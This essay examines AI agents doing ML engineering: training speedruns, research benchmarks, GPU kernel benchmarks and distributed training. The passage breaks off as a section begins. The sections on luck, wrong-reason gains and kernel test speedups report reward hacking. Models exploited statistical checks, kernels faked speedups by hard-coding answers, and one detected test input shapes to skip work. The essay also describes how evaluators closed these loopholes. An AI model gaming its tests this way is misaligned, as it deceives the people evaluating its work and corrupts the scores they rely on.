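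The most striking result comes from a test that Anthropic repeats for every new model, described in its *When AI builds itself*. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sped the code up by an average of about 3x. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

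Comparisons with people have been less favorable to agents in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28. On one track, which counts training steps, contestants may change only the optimizer, the schedules, the initial parameter values and some hyperparameters. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how two agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, spent two weeks on this track in the spring. They made about 10,000 training runs, using 14,000 GPU hours. Both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, and Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930.

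In August, the company published a much larger experiment, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, with 153 runs by 18 models. This time the agents had no internet access, because earlier ones had relied too much on other contestants' entries. They started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps, and the latest human entry claimed 2,600. Each run had eight H200 GPUs. The company usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one after about a day:

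| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap to the human record | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost every model found the same useful ideas, such as limiting the size of updates and averaging the parameters near the end of training, and all of these ideas were similar to published ones.

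The figure was much lower on *NanoGPT-Bench*, built by the company Intology, where Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch recovered 9.3% of the progress people had made. According to Prime Intellect, people took five months to make that progress, while the agents had about 2.7 days on eight GPUs without internet access. The agents spent most of their compute on tuning hyperparameters. Claude Code and autoresearch considered new algorithms more often than Codex, but still tended to avoid implementing them.

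### Why the results are so far apart

A program can run 52 times as fast only if at least 98% of its original running time was avoidable. A company that spends billions of dollars on training is unlikely to have that much waste left in its main training code. Anthropic similarly warns that the multiple depends heavily on the starting code and isn't a speedup of real training. The rise from 3x to 52x on the same task is still strong evidence that the models got better at this work.

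The human baselines in these comparisons vary just as much. Anthropic's figure is for one researcher working for at most a day. The speedrun record comes from a community of enthusiasts who build on each other's entries and who found most of the easy improvements long ago. A model can therefore far outperform a skilled person working for an afternoon and still recover only a small fraction of what dozens of people achieve in five months.

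Agents also do better with more time and more information. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap to the human record and Opus 5 about 36%. Two runs of the same model typically differ by about 54 steps at that point, so the 35-step difference between Fable 5 and Opus 5 could be luck. Fable 5 built most of its lead later, in a run that lasted three times as long. GPT-5.5 set records in the spring, when it had two weeks to work and could learn from other people's entries. In August it started from the baseline without internet access, and its best run lasted about a day and closed 8.1% of the gap. These two tests can't show which of the differences mattered most.

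The results also depend on whether a task rewards tuning or requires a new algorithm. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) object that an agent can win on MLE-Bench by preparing the data cleverly and combining several standard models, without changing the algorithm that trains them. In their benchmark, *AI4AI-Bench*, the agent must improve the training algorithm itself. The benchmark consists of ten research repositories, covering methods from fine-tuning to pruning (removing parameters that a model can do without). The agent has four hours on one GPU and can check its ideas as often as it wants against a quick substitute for the final score. Its code then runs from scratch for up to 12 hours, and an evaluator hidden from the agent grades the result.

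Because the ten tasks use different measures, Chi and colleagues convert them to one scale, on which the repository's original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. For pruning, the measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so they compare its logarithm, which is the loss itself. If an agent reduces perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2, the loss falls from 3.98 to 2.79, which is 30% of the way to zero. The score is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37.

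Across 290 attempts by six systems, the average score was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. These scores are better than they look, because a perplexity of 1 would mean predicting every word with certainty, which no model can do, and nobody knows what a good human researcher would score. More worrying, 124 of the attempts scored below 0.1, which means the agent left the repository worse than it found it or produced no model at all.

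Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 adjusted things like hyperparameters, model size and the length of training without changing how the model learns. Their average score was 0.126. The other 122 changed the objective, the update rule, the training signal or the data, and averaged 0.226. This doesn't prove that changing the algorithm caused the higher scores, since stronger models may be better at everything and also more likely to change the algorithm. But higher reasoning effort, which lets a model think for longer, raised the share of submissions that changed how the model learns from 8% to 64%, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196. The agents' preference for tuning therefore seems to be partly a default that more reasoning can change.

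When time is short, it is sensible to adjust a number rather than write a new training objective. The adjustment takes seconds and usually leaves the program working, whereas a new objective may need hours of debugging before it beats the old one. An agent that looks only at the next score will adjust the number. Yang and colleagues found something similar in reinforcement learning, where models drifted toward programs that finish quickly.

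People disagree about how much this limits AI progress. Chi and colleagues argue that algorithms matter most, because a better algorithm improves every later training run, including the one that produces the next agent. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer are years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Karpathy's 20 changes support Anthropic's view a little, because modest adjustments to a small model also helped a larger one. His dataset change suggests that the biggest gains may come from decisions outside the file the agent is allowed to edit.

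### What an improvement costs

None of these scores account for cost. Fable 5's best speedrun result used eight GPUs for 8.7 days, or about 1,700 GPU-hours. At $3 per hour, roughly what Karpathy pays for a slightly older type of GPU, that is about $5,000, not including the cost of running Fable 5.

One way to account for spending is the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an agent would achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to make easy gains quickly and then stop improving, while people start more slowly but keep finding new gains, so the agent achieves more until the budget passes the horizon. If people need c dollars for each 1% of improvement and the agent's total gain levels off at g percent, the horizon is g × c dollars.

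Contestants in the speedrun track that measures training time have cut the record from about 45 minutes to under 2 since 2024. A 1% improvement takes a person very roughly 16 hours, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour. An agent that stops making progress after improving the time by 1% therefore has a horizon of about $2,500. In a 2026 trial that allowed up to $10,000 per run, Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of about $3,300 and GPT-5.5 about $2,300. Both started from code that people had already optimized for almost two years.

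These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human costs, which nobody knows precisely. If people could achieve 1% for $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400. The agents spent about 70 to 90% of their budget on running experiments. Managing the GPUs better would have saved money, but it probably wouldn't have raised the horizon much, because the agents were running out of improvements. Both models are older than Fable 5, which might have kept finding improvements for longer.

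The horizon compares an agent working alone with people working alone. A researcher who lets an agent make the easy gains first and then takes over could do better than either, and that is closer to how AI companies work.

### How luck looks like progress

A unit test normally gives the same result every time, but the loss from a training run varies even if the code stays the same, because the initial parameters and the order of the examples are random. An agent that runs many experiments and keeps the best will therefore select for luck as well as quality.

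Suppose an agent makes a change that has no effect at all, runs the training script 20 times with different random seeds and reports the lowest loss. Say the losses follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The lowest of n losses is then on average

μ − c(n) · σ, where c(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal distribution. For 20 runs, c is 1.87. The useless change therefore looks about 1.9 standard deviations better than the average run, which would be an impressive result if it came from a single planned experiment. The same arithmetic applies to 20 different useless changes with one run each, which is closer to what happens in a loop like Karpathy's. With 100 runs, c is 2.5, and with 700 it is about 3.1.

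A lucky result does further damage if the agent keeps it, because it becomes the score to beat. If the next idea is a real improvement of one standard deviation, it still needs another 0.87 standard deviations of luck to beat that score in a single run, which happens about 19% of the time. The agent would therefore reject the good change and keep the useless one about four times out of five.

The remedy is to run the winner again with new seeds, since the new runs won't share its luck. In the speedrun experiment, an agent could claim a record only after Prime Intellect's script had trained its version eight times and the average loss was below 3.27859, slightly under the official target of 3.28. The company chose this margin so that about one claim in a thousand would pass by luck alone. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 for a single run. The best of 20 runs would then beat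 the average by about 0.0024 through luck, well over the margin of 0.0014. The average of eight new runs varies much less, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005.

The drawback is that confirming a result takes eight times as much compute as a quick look. This may be why good agents differed so much from bad ones in how well they handled noise. Weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after one bad run, or took their own crashes as proof that an idea was wrong. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of bugs it had introduced. Stronger models ran borderline ideas on three seeds and went to eight only when the odds looked good. They also retried earlier failures after the rest of the code had changed. Fable 5 started testing pairs of changes that each made results worse alone but helped in combination.

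The agents had received a noise estimate that was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, they measured the noise themselves, and most of those runs ended up near the top of the table. In 42 runs, they also discovered that the same code with the same seed gives slightly different losses, because GPUs don't always do their arithmetic in the same order. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent can compare two versions on the same seed and detect a difference that the noise would otherwise hide, without needing more runs.

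Older models were much easier to fool. In the trial with $10,000 budgets, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both appeared to make progress on the speedrun, but their final versions were no faster than the starting code when people reran them.

### Lower loss for the wrong reason

New seeds don't help if an agent has adapted its code to the validation text. VentureBeat reports that a user on autoresearch's discussion page asked whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. The agent never trains on that text, but it keeps the changes that work on it. After hundreds of these decisions, some of the gain may come from quirks of those passages, and repeating the test will reproduce that gain. The usual protection is to hold back a second set of text for a final check. Karpathy tested a related concern, that the changes would help only the small model, and found that they also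 helped a larger one.

Reward hacking is another risk. In Prime Intellect's earlier runs, some models exploited the number of samples to pass the statistical test. The company then fixed the seeds and moved the check into a file the agents couldn't edit. A separate model audited every run each hour, but the company switched it off after hundreds of reports with no cheating. On the other track of the speedrun, Opus 4.8 made training stop as soon as the loss reached the target, and the contest's maintainer considered the change too brittle to accept. Faulty tests have also inflated results for GPU kernels.

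Some tasks make such tricks very difficult. In one task from Vals AI's *RSI Index*, an agent has 24 hours to write a program that compresses 100 megabytes of text. The program has to restore every byte exactly, and its own size counts toward the total, so the agent gains nothing by hiding the text inside it. The score also has no random noise to exploit. Claude Fable 5.2 went from a baseline of 2.92 bits per byte to 1.2505, at a cost of $443. The reference program, a specialized compressor called NNCP, needs 1.2435. Evidently, a frontier agent can come very close to strong specialist work in a day when the score is exact and hard to cheat.

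Few questions in AI research have a score like that. A company usually wants to know whether a change will improve a very large model, and an experiment of a few minutes on a small one is only a rough guide. The agents in Chi and colleagues' study could consult the substitute score, a quick check, without limit, but more than two-fifths of their attempts still ended below the original algorithm. Kahn writes that Karpathy expects companies to deal with this in stages, with swarms of agents tuning small models and the most promising ideas moving up to larger and larger ones. Each stage leaves fewer ideas to test but makes every test more expensive, and nobody will repeat a months-long run at the final stage eight times to find out whether the result was luck.

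## Where do GPU kernels fall?

Kernels are easier to score automatically than most AI research. A PyTorch version of the operation usually exists already, so a program can check that a new kernel gives the same output and then time it. But good kernels are rare in public code, and engineers have to rewrite many of them for each new generation of chips. Kernels should therefore be among the hardest ML code for language models if models mainly need to have seen many examples, but among the easiest if reliable automatic scoring matters more.

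### What a kernel author does

A programmer writing a GPU kernel decides which data to bring from the GPU's slow main memory into its small, fast memory, and when. The programmer also divides the work among thousands of threads, which run the same instructions on different pieces of the data. Threads that share fast memory have to wait for each other at the right moments, or one may read a number before another has written it.

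Suppose a network multiplies each of a billion numbers by 3 and then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. At two bytes per number, the list takes up 2 GB. With a separate kernel for each operation, the GPU reads and writes the whole list twice, moving 8 GB in total. A fused kernel reads each number once, does both operations and writes the result, moving 4 GB. The arithmetic is the same either way and takes negligible time, so if the GPU can move 4 TB per second, fusion cuts the time from 2 milliseconds to 1. In general, a chain of k operations of this kind needs 2k passes through main memory without fusion and 2 with it, so fusion can make the chain up to k times as fast.

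Multiplying two large matrices is different, because the GPU uses each number thousands of times. The programmer cuts the matrices into tiles that fit into fast memory, reuses each tile as often as possible and loads the next one while the GPU is working on the last. Arithmetic is then the bottleneck, so reducing memory traffic further doesn't help much. The best kernels do the arithmetic on Tensor Cores, units in NVIDIA's chips that multiply small blocks of numbers at once.

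Sometimes fusion requires a new algorithm. Standard attention writes out a table with a score for every pair of words, and this table quadruples in size when the text doubles in length. FlashAttention computes the table one tile at a time and keeps running totals, so it never stores the whole table.

### CUDA and Triton

Most kernel programmers write in CUDA or Triton. CUDA is NVIDIA's extension of C and C++, and it gives the programmer control over individual threads and over what is kept in fast memory. In Triton, a language embedded in Python, the programmer describes operations on whole tiles of data, and a compiler divides the work among threads, schedules data loads and chooses which of the chip's instructions to use.

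Xing, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *FlashInfer-Bench*, had language models write the same kernels in CUDA and Triton for NVIDIA's B200, a chip from the recent Blackwell generation. The Triton kernels were correct more often and ran faster. In one matrix multiplication, GPT-5's CUDA kernel took 0.5 milliseconds and its Triton kernel took 0.11. The CUDA kernel loaded a tile, waited, computed and waited again, and it used an older type of Tensor Core instruction. The Triton compiler overlapped loading with computing and chose the instructions that are new in Blackwell, so GPT-5 didn't have to write them itself.

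An expert can still get better performance from CUDA than from Triton, because CUDA exposes details that Triton hides. GPT-5 could not do this, even when Xing and colleagues told it which techniques the best attention kernels use and how to write the relevant instructions. In ten attempts, it never produced a correct CUDA kernel that used those techniques.

### Scarce examples and fast checks

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that CUDA makes up only 0.073% of The Stack, a large collection of public code. Some of the best kernels, including many that PyTorch calls, are not public.

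The public examples also go out of date quickly. FlashAttention appeared in 2022, five years after the Transformer, and adapting it to NVIDIA's Hopper chips took until two years after their release. Ouyang and colleagues note that FlashAttention-2's hardware utilization was 47% lower on a Hopper chip than on the previous generation. Its successor for Hopper is an entirely different algorithm. A model that has learned the old kernel perfectly will therefore write a correct but slow kernel for the new chip.

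However, kernels meet nearly all of Wei's conditions for a task that is easy to verify. The PyTorch version defines the right answer, many checks can run at once, and running time is a continuous measure of how good a kernel is. Timing is also much less noisy than the loss from a training run, since a program can run a kernel thousands of times and take the average. Compiling is often the slowest step. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* that it takes a minute or more per CUDA kernel, after which the test itself is quick. An agent can still try hundreds of kernels in the time one serious training run takes.

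### From under 20% to about half

KernelBench, which Ouyang and colleagues published in February 2025, is the standard test in this field. It has 250 tasks. Level 1 contains 100 single operations, Level 2 contains 100 short sequences of operations that a kernel could fuse, and Level 3 contains 50 complete neural networks. The model gets PyTorch code and has to return a faster version. A program compares the outputs on five random inputs and measures both running times. The main measure combines correctness with speed:

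fast_p = (1/N) · Σ 1(kernel i is correct and its speedup is greater than p)

Here N is the number of tasks, the speedup is PyTorch's time divided by the kernel's, and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If 60 of 100 kernels are correct and 25 of those beat PyTorch, fast_0 is 60% and fast_1 is 25%.

The models of early 2025 beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks. They did much better when they could see compiler errors, test results and a breakdown of where the time went. The newest scores for general-purpose models come from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, who made the tests stricter and gave each model five independent attempts without any feedback. This is how fast_1 has changed:

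| Model and method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, one attempt | 12% | 36% | 2% |
| DeepSeek R1, ten rounds with feedback | 43% | 72% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5, best of five attempts, stricter tests | 52% | 65% | 32% |

GPT-5.5 solved 98% of all the tasks correctly and beat PyTorch on 53%, so the remaining difficulty on this benchmark is mostly speed. The geometric mean speed of its kernels was 0.88 times PyTorch's. These figures understate what agents can do, because the model worked without the compiler and timer that kernel engineers use. DeepSeek R1 doubled its Level 2 score once it had both.

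Systems built specifically to write kernels score higher. A comparison in *LLM4LLM* (2026) lists three that beat PyTorch on 98 to 100% of Level 2 tasks on one type of GPU, with average speedups of about 2.7 to 3.6 times. But PyTorch's default mode is not hard to beat on these tasks, because it runs each operation as a separate kernel. *SOLAR* (2026) calculates that perfectly fused versions could achieve average speedups of 4.3 times on Level 1, 21.6 on Level 2 and 54.6 on Level 3 before reaching the hardware's limits. Kernels may never reach these speedups, but the figures show that a kernel can easily beat PyTorch and still be much slower than the hardware allows.

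### Speedups that came from the test

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write and improve CUDA kernels for KernelBench tasks. Its public archive holds about 30,000 kernels, which *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) attributes to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the most impressive speedups came from flaws in the tests. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) describes the fault as passing on the tested inputs while silently failing on others the kernels are supposed to handle.

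Lange and colleagues at Sakana examined the problem in a later paper, which shows kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. Some skipped work that didn't affect the tested output, and others hard-coded answers for particular inputs. The team then ran a newer version of its system on the 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2 and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. Excluding tasks with known loopholes lowered the average to 1.49 times.

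Many of the loopholes were in the tasks. The research organization METR judged about 40 tasks faulty, some because their outputs barely changed from one input to the next. Zhang and colleagues dropped three tasks because the correct answer was always zero, so a kernel could pass without computing anything.

Zhang and colleagues' most extreme example is a GPT-5.5 kernel for ReLU that appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch. KernelBench drew its test inputs from between 0 and 1, and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. The kernel checked whether the input had the same dimensions as the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. For any other dimensions it ran a correct ReLU, so testing it on other sizes would not have exposed the trick. They caught it by rerunning every kernel on inputs with the same dimensions but with the values multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1.

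An unfair comparison distorted the scores even more than cheating. The original benchmark ran PyTorch without a common setting that sends matrix multiplications through the Tensor Cores at slightly lower precision. A model could therefore beat PyTorch by using the Tensor Cores through NVIDIA's standard library, without writing a better kernel. Turning the setting on for PyTorch as well changed the results on 21% of the tasks, while the new inputs alone changed them on 12%. Together, the two corrections cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88. In a number format where PyTorch uses the Tensor Cores by default, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on Level 2, so it could beat a fair baseline when fusing operations saved time.

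Other groups have closed further loopholes. While building *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark of 235 kernels from recent AI models, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA flagged 14.5% of their own agent's submissions for reward hacking. Their test program fixes the GPU's clock speed so that a faster-running chip can't make a kernel look faster. It also clears the cache before timing, runs every submission in a separate process and scans the code for known tricks. Xing and colleagues also isolate each kernel, partly so that it can't copy the reference answer left in memory.

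These repairs seem to work. After tightening their tests, Zhang and colleagues had two language models inspect all 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. The models agreed on six suspects, and a human review found that four of them, under 1% of the total, exploited loopholes, although both models may have missed some tricks. But people generally found each loophole only after a model had used it, so a new test probably needs a period of use and repair before anyone can trust its scores or train models on it. Reinforcement learning on the original ReLU task would have rewarded GPT-5.5's trick far more than any legitimate kernel.

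### Agents against expert kernels

An AI company already has kernels that are much faster than PyTorch's defaults, so kernels written by specialists are a more useful comparison. Xing and colleagues took their tasks from software that serves language models to users. They recorded the kernels' inputs while three models answered real prompts, and kept 1,600 of these cases. For most tasks, the baseline was FlashInfer, a library of expert kernels.

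The agents, built on models from 2025 such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did well only on simple problems. They came close to the experts or beat them on RMSNorm, which rescales a list of numbers and is limited by memory speed. They reached less than half the expert speed in most cases on attention, in both Triton and CUDA, and on matrix multiplication in Triton. They did well at matrix multiplication in CUDA largely because some of them had learned to call NVIDIA's library instead of writing a kernel. That is often the right decision in practice, but it gives little evidence of whether the model can write a kernel.

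Of the 32 errors that Xing and colleagues examined, 30 were failures to compile. Some models called functions that don't exist or misused real ones, which Xing and colleagues attribute to the small amount of Triton code in the training data. In CUDA, the models kept using older Tensor Core instructions even when given documentation for the new ones. We would expect these errors if training-data coverage were the main obstacle.

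Results from later in 2026 look very different. Lin and colleagues measure how close a kernel comes to the hardware's limit:

score = (b − L) / ((t − L) + (b − L))

Here t is the kernel's running time, b is the baseline's running time and L is the shortest time the hardware allows for that computation. A kernel that only matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. Their agent's median score was 0.732, which corresponds to removing about 63% of the avoidable time in the baseline.

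Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *D2K-Bench*, published the most direct comparison with experts in October. Their 26 tasks come from production software for training and running language models, and an agent has 350 turns to write, test and improve a Triton kernel on a B200. Each agent attempted every task twice. The second time it also received hints that explained the expert's algorithm, the path of the data through memory and the low-level tricks, but not the expert's code. A score of 1 stands for the speed of the first correct kernel that Claude Fable 5 wrote for the task, which was itself about 18 times as fast as the plain PyTorch version:

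| Author of the kernels | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Human experts | 2.33 | n/a |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.16 | 1.38 |

Without any help, GPT-6 Astra's kernels were 15% faster than the experts' on average. The comparison favors the agents somewhat, because they could tune each kernel to the 85 test cases, while the expert kernels come from libraries that have to serve many users. The agents also wrote in Triton, so they didn't have to write the instructions that the models of 2025 had failed to handle in CUDA. Even so, this result came less than a year after *FlashInfer-Bench* was published. There are presumably more public kernels for Blackwell now, but the larger change is probably that newer models are much better at using compiler output and timing results.

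One task shows what the hints contained. Muon, an optimizer for training neural networks, repeatedly transforms a large rectangular matrix. The obvious program multiplies by this matrix twice in each of five steps, for a total of ten large multiplications. The expert version carries out most of the steps on a smaller square matrix, so it needs only four large multiplications. Tuning the first program would not produce the second. Some kernels for this task ran faster than the limit L in Lin and colleagues' score, because that limit assumes the original algorithm.

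The hints brought Claude Opus 4.8 almost exactly level with the experts, so it could carry out much of a good design once it had one. Li and colleagues also asked each model for a written plan and had another language model grade it. GPT-5.6 Sol's plans scored 72 out of 100 and GPT-6 Astra's scored 73, but Sol's unaided kernels ran at half the speed of Astra's. Most of Astra's lead therefore seems to come from turning a plan into fast code, which an agent can practise against a score.

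### From one kernel to a whole system

A fast kernel is only useful if it works inside a larger program. In *FastKernels*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) had five agents rewrite kernels from production software, then put the best ones back into 11 complete AI models, including language models and image generators. Tested alone, the kernels from the four strongest agents were on average 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as the originals, depending on the agent and the size of the task. Inside the complete models, the best average speedup was 1.25 times.

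Part of the loss came from kernels that broke. Each agent had two sets of winning kernels, and only 22 of the 110 combinations of a set and a model ran correctly without changes. Most of the faults that Oliaro and colleagues could trace were conflicts with PyTorch's compiler or crashes on input sizes that weren't in the isolated test. Kernels also interfered with each other. Of 71 large kernels that had won on their own, 26 gave wrong results when the smaller kernels inside them came from the same agent. When the agents rewrote the large kernels on top of the small ones, the number that worked together rose from 45 to 80.

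The rest of the loss follows from Amdahl's law, since speeding up a kernel that takes up little of the running time can't save much time overall. One image-recognition model ran 2.2 times as fast because the new kernels covered most of its work. Language models stayed within 6% of their original speed, and their kernels are among those experts have worked on hardest.

Integrating kernels into a model seems to depend on how an agent works as well as on the language model behind it. In every isolated test, Claude Code's kernels matched or beat those of KDA, a system that adds planning and review steps to the same Claude model. Yet KDA's kernels could be made to work in all 11 models, compared with only 6 for Claude Code's first set.

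*InferenceBench* (2026) starts from the other end and asks agents to speed up a whole serving system, the software that runs a trained model for its users. An agent has two hours, one H100 GPU and a language model with 7 billion parameters. It may install any software, change any setting or write its own kernels. The finished server must keep at least 95% of the original accuracy on a set of exam questions, and a second agent checks for cheating, such as swapping in a smaller model. A run that fails either check or leaves a broken server counts as no speedup. These are some of the results, as multiples of the speed of a plain PyTorch server:

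| Method | Overall | Reading long prompts | Writing long answers | Many users at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC, an automatic search over settings | 11.53 | 4.37 | 15.23 | 46.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.08 | 3.47 | 12.03 | 33.93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.22 | 3.06 | 2.59 | 19.11 |
| vLLM with its default settings | 4.05 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 48.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.25 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 19.02 |

The overall figure also includes a fourth test that mixes the other three. Agents chose vLLM, a free program for serving language models, in 169 of 180 runs. When serving many users at once, every agent did worse than vLLM with its default settings. The agents mentioned most of the relevant techniques in their notes but rarely tried them. The median run tested only one set of vLLM settings other than the defaults. In 63 runs, the agent failed a check or left a server that didn't work, sometimes after measuring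 a good configuration.

The automatic search had a narrower job because people had already chosen the program and which settings to vary. It won by trying many combinations and keeping the best, much as the classical tuner did on Karpathy's training script. None of the 15 agent setups used a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra, so current agents may do better. But getting feedback on this task also takes longer than it does for a kernel. A bad combination can crash the server on launch or leave it recompiling for tens of minutes, a large part of the two-hour limit.

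### What a faster kernel is worth

The best-known case of a company using AI-written kernel code in its own training came from Google DeepMind in May 2025. Its system AlphaEvolve needs a person to supply instructions, an initial program and an evaluator that scores new versions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how language models then propose changes to programs in a database, the evaluator compiles and scores the results, and the best correct ones go back into the database as material for the next round. The selection also preserves some variety so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

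AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces. According to the announcement quoted in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, this sped up an important kernel in Gemini, Google's language model, by 23% and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%.

The kernel's original share of the training time can be calculated from these two numbers. If that share is f and the kernel's own running time fell by a fraction r, the total training time fell by a fraction f · r. If "23%" means that the kernel took 23% less time, f is 0.01/0.23, or about 4.3%. If it means that the kernel did 23% more work per second, its running time fell by 1 − 1/1.23, or 18.7%, and f is about 5.3%. Because the 1% is rounded, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%.

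A 1% saving is worth $1 million on a $100 million training run, and the company can reuse the kernel in later runs. But on the central estimates, even cutting the kernel's running time to zero would have shortened Gemini's training by only 4 to 5%. To save much more, an agent would have to find similar savings in many other kernels and in the time that chips spend exchanging data and waiting for each other.

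## Where does distributed training fall?

Agents have done better than might be expected at the code that coordinates many chips during training, largely because they can often use a few chips to reproduce a fault from a much larger run. This code should be much harder for them than kernels are, because a program can check a kernel on one GPU in about a minute, while some faults in distributed training show up only when hundreds or thousands of chips run at once.

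### One small model on four chips

Companies split training across many chips because it saves time and because large models don't fit on one chip. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, needs about 810 GB for its parameters alone at two bytes each, which is several times the memory of a single GPU.

A toy model with four layers, each a table of 1,000 × 1,000 parameters, has 4 million parameters in total. A batch contains 64 examples, and each layer turns an example's 1,000 numbers into 1,000 new ones. There are three main ways to train this model on four chips.

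In data parallelism, which nanochat uses, each chip has a full copy of the model and works on 16 of the 64 examples. The chips then average their 4 million gradients with an all-reduce, which *The Life of a Token* (2026) defines as combining data across a group of chips and returning the result to all of them.

In tensor parallelism, each chip holds a quarter of every layer. It multiplies 250 of an example's 1,000 numbers by its share of the parameters to get a partial total for each of the 1,000 outputs. The chips must add up these partial totals with an all-reduce before the next layer can start.

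In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds one whole layer and passes its outputs to the next chip. The gradients later travel back the same way. If the batch moves through in one piece, three of the four chips are always idle. Engineers therefore cut it into smaller pieces, so that the first chip can start on the second piece while the second chip works on the first. With p chips, m pieces and layers that take equally long, the idle share of the time is

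(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

For four chips, this is 75% with one piece and 27% with eight.

| Method | What each chip holds | What the chips exchange | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The whole model | 4 million gradients per chip | Once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | A quarter of every layer | 64,000 partial totals per chip | At every layer, forward and back |
| Pipeline parallelism | One layer | 64,000 outputs, and later their gradients | Between neighboring chips, piece by piece |

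Large runs combine all three kinds of parallelism. With 128 chips, an engineer might split each layer across 8 chips and the sequence of layers into 4 stages, so that one copy of the model takes up 32 chips, and then train four copies in parallel. Modern frameworks often also split the stored parameters and optimizer state among the data-parallel copies, as *DynaTrain* (2026) describes, and gather each part only when a calculation needs it.

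### How it breaks

An all-reduce finishes only when every chip has joined. If a bug makes one chip skip it, the others wait forever, which is a deadlock. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, describe a run at Amazon that never completed its first step. Every GPU was busy and the log showed nothing, while one exchange stayed pending on a single chip. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that a hanging job writes no logs until a timeout after 30 or 60 minutes.

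A slow chip holds up all the others each time they exchange data, and a broken one usually stops the run. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a run on 10,000 chips loses one about every four hours. At that size, ByteDance often needed more than ten minutes to restart a run.

Other faults come from combining parts incorrectly. In one model that Wen and colleagues tested, the eight chips that shared each layer had already summed a gradient. The software then added their eight identical totals together, so some parameters received eight times the correct gradient.

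Restarts depend on checkpoints, which are saved copies of the training state. A checkpoint must restore every chip's share of the parameters, the position in the data and the optimizer's counters. After one restart, the optimizer's step count was missing, and the loss differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run. Neither this fault nor the previous one stopped the training.

### Why agents should struggle

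Suppose a GPU costs $3 an hour. A 30-minute test costs $1.50 on one GPU and $1,500 on 1,000 GPUs. An agent that runs 100 such tests, about as many experiments as autoresearch runs in a night, would spend $150 on one GPU or $150,000 on 1,000. If a large test deadlocks at the end, waiting another 30 minutes for the timeout adds $1,500.

These prices also affect whether an agent saves money. At $150 an hour, a full day of an engineer's time costs $1,200, less than one large test. An agent that replaces that day of work but needs one more large test than the engineer would lose money, even if the agent itself were free. On a single GPU, the engineer's time is nearly the whole cost, so an agent can fail hundreds of times and still save money.

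Diagnosis is slow for people too. Wen and colleagues cite a study of 428 failures on one company's training platform, in which engineers had to analyze logs by hand in 90% of cases. The failures that users escalated took an average of almost 35 hours to diagnose. When one chip fails, the others often report only a communication error, so thousands of machines may log the same misleading message. The same symptom can come from broken hardware or a mistake in someone's code.

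Language models' training data covers only part of distributed training. Several training frameworks are public, including NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, but the leading AI companies keep their own systems and records of their failures private. A model trained on public text therefore has little chance to learn how a particular fault looks on a particular company's cluster.

### Writing the code

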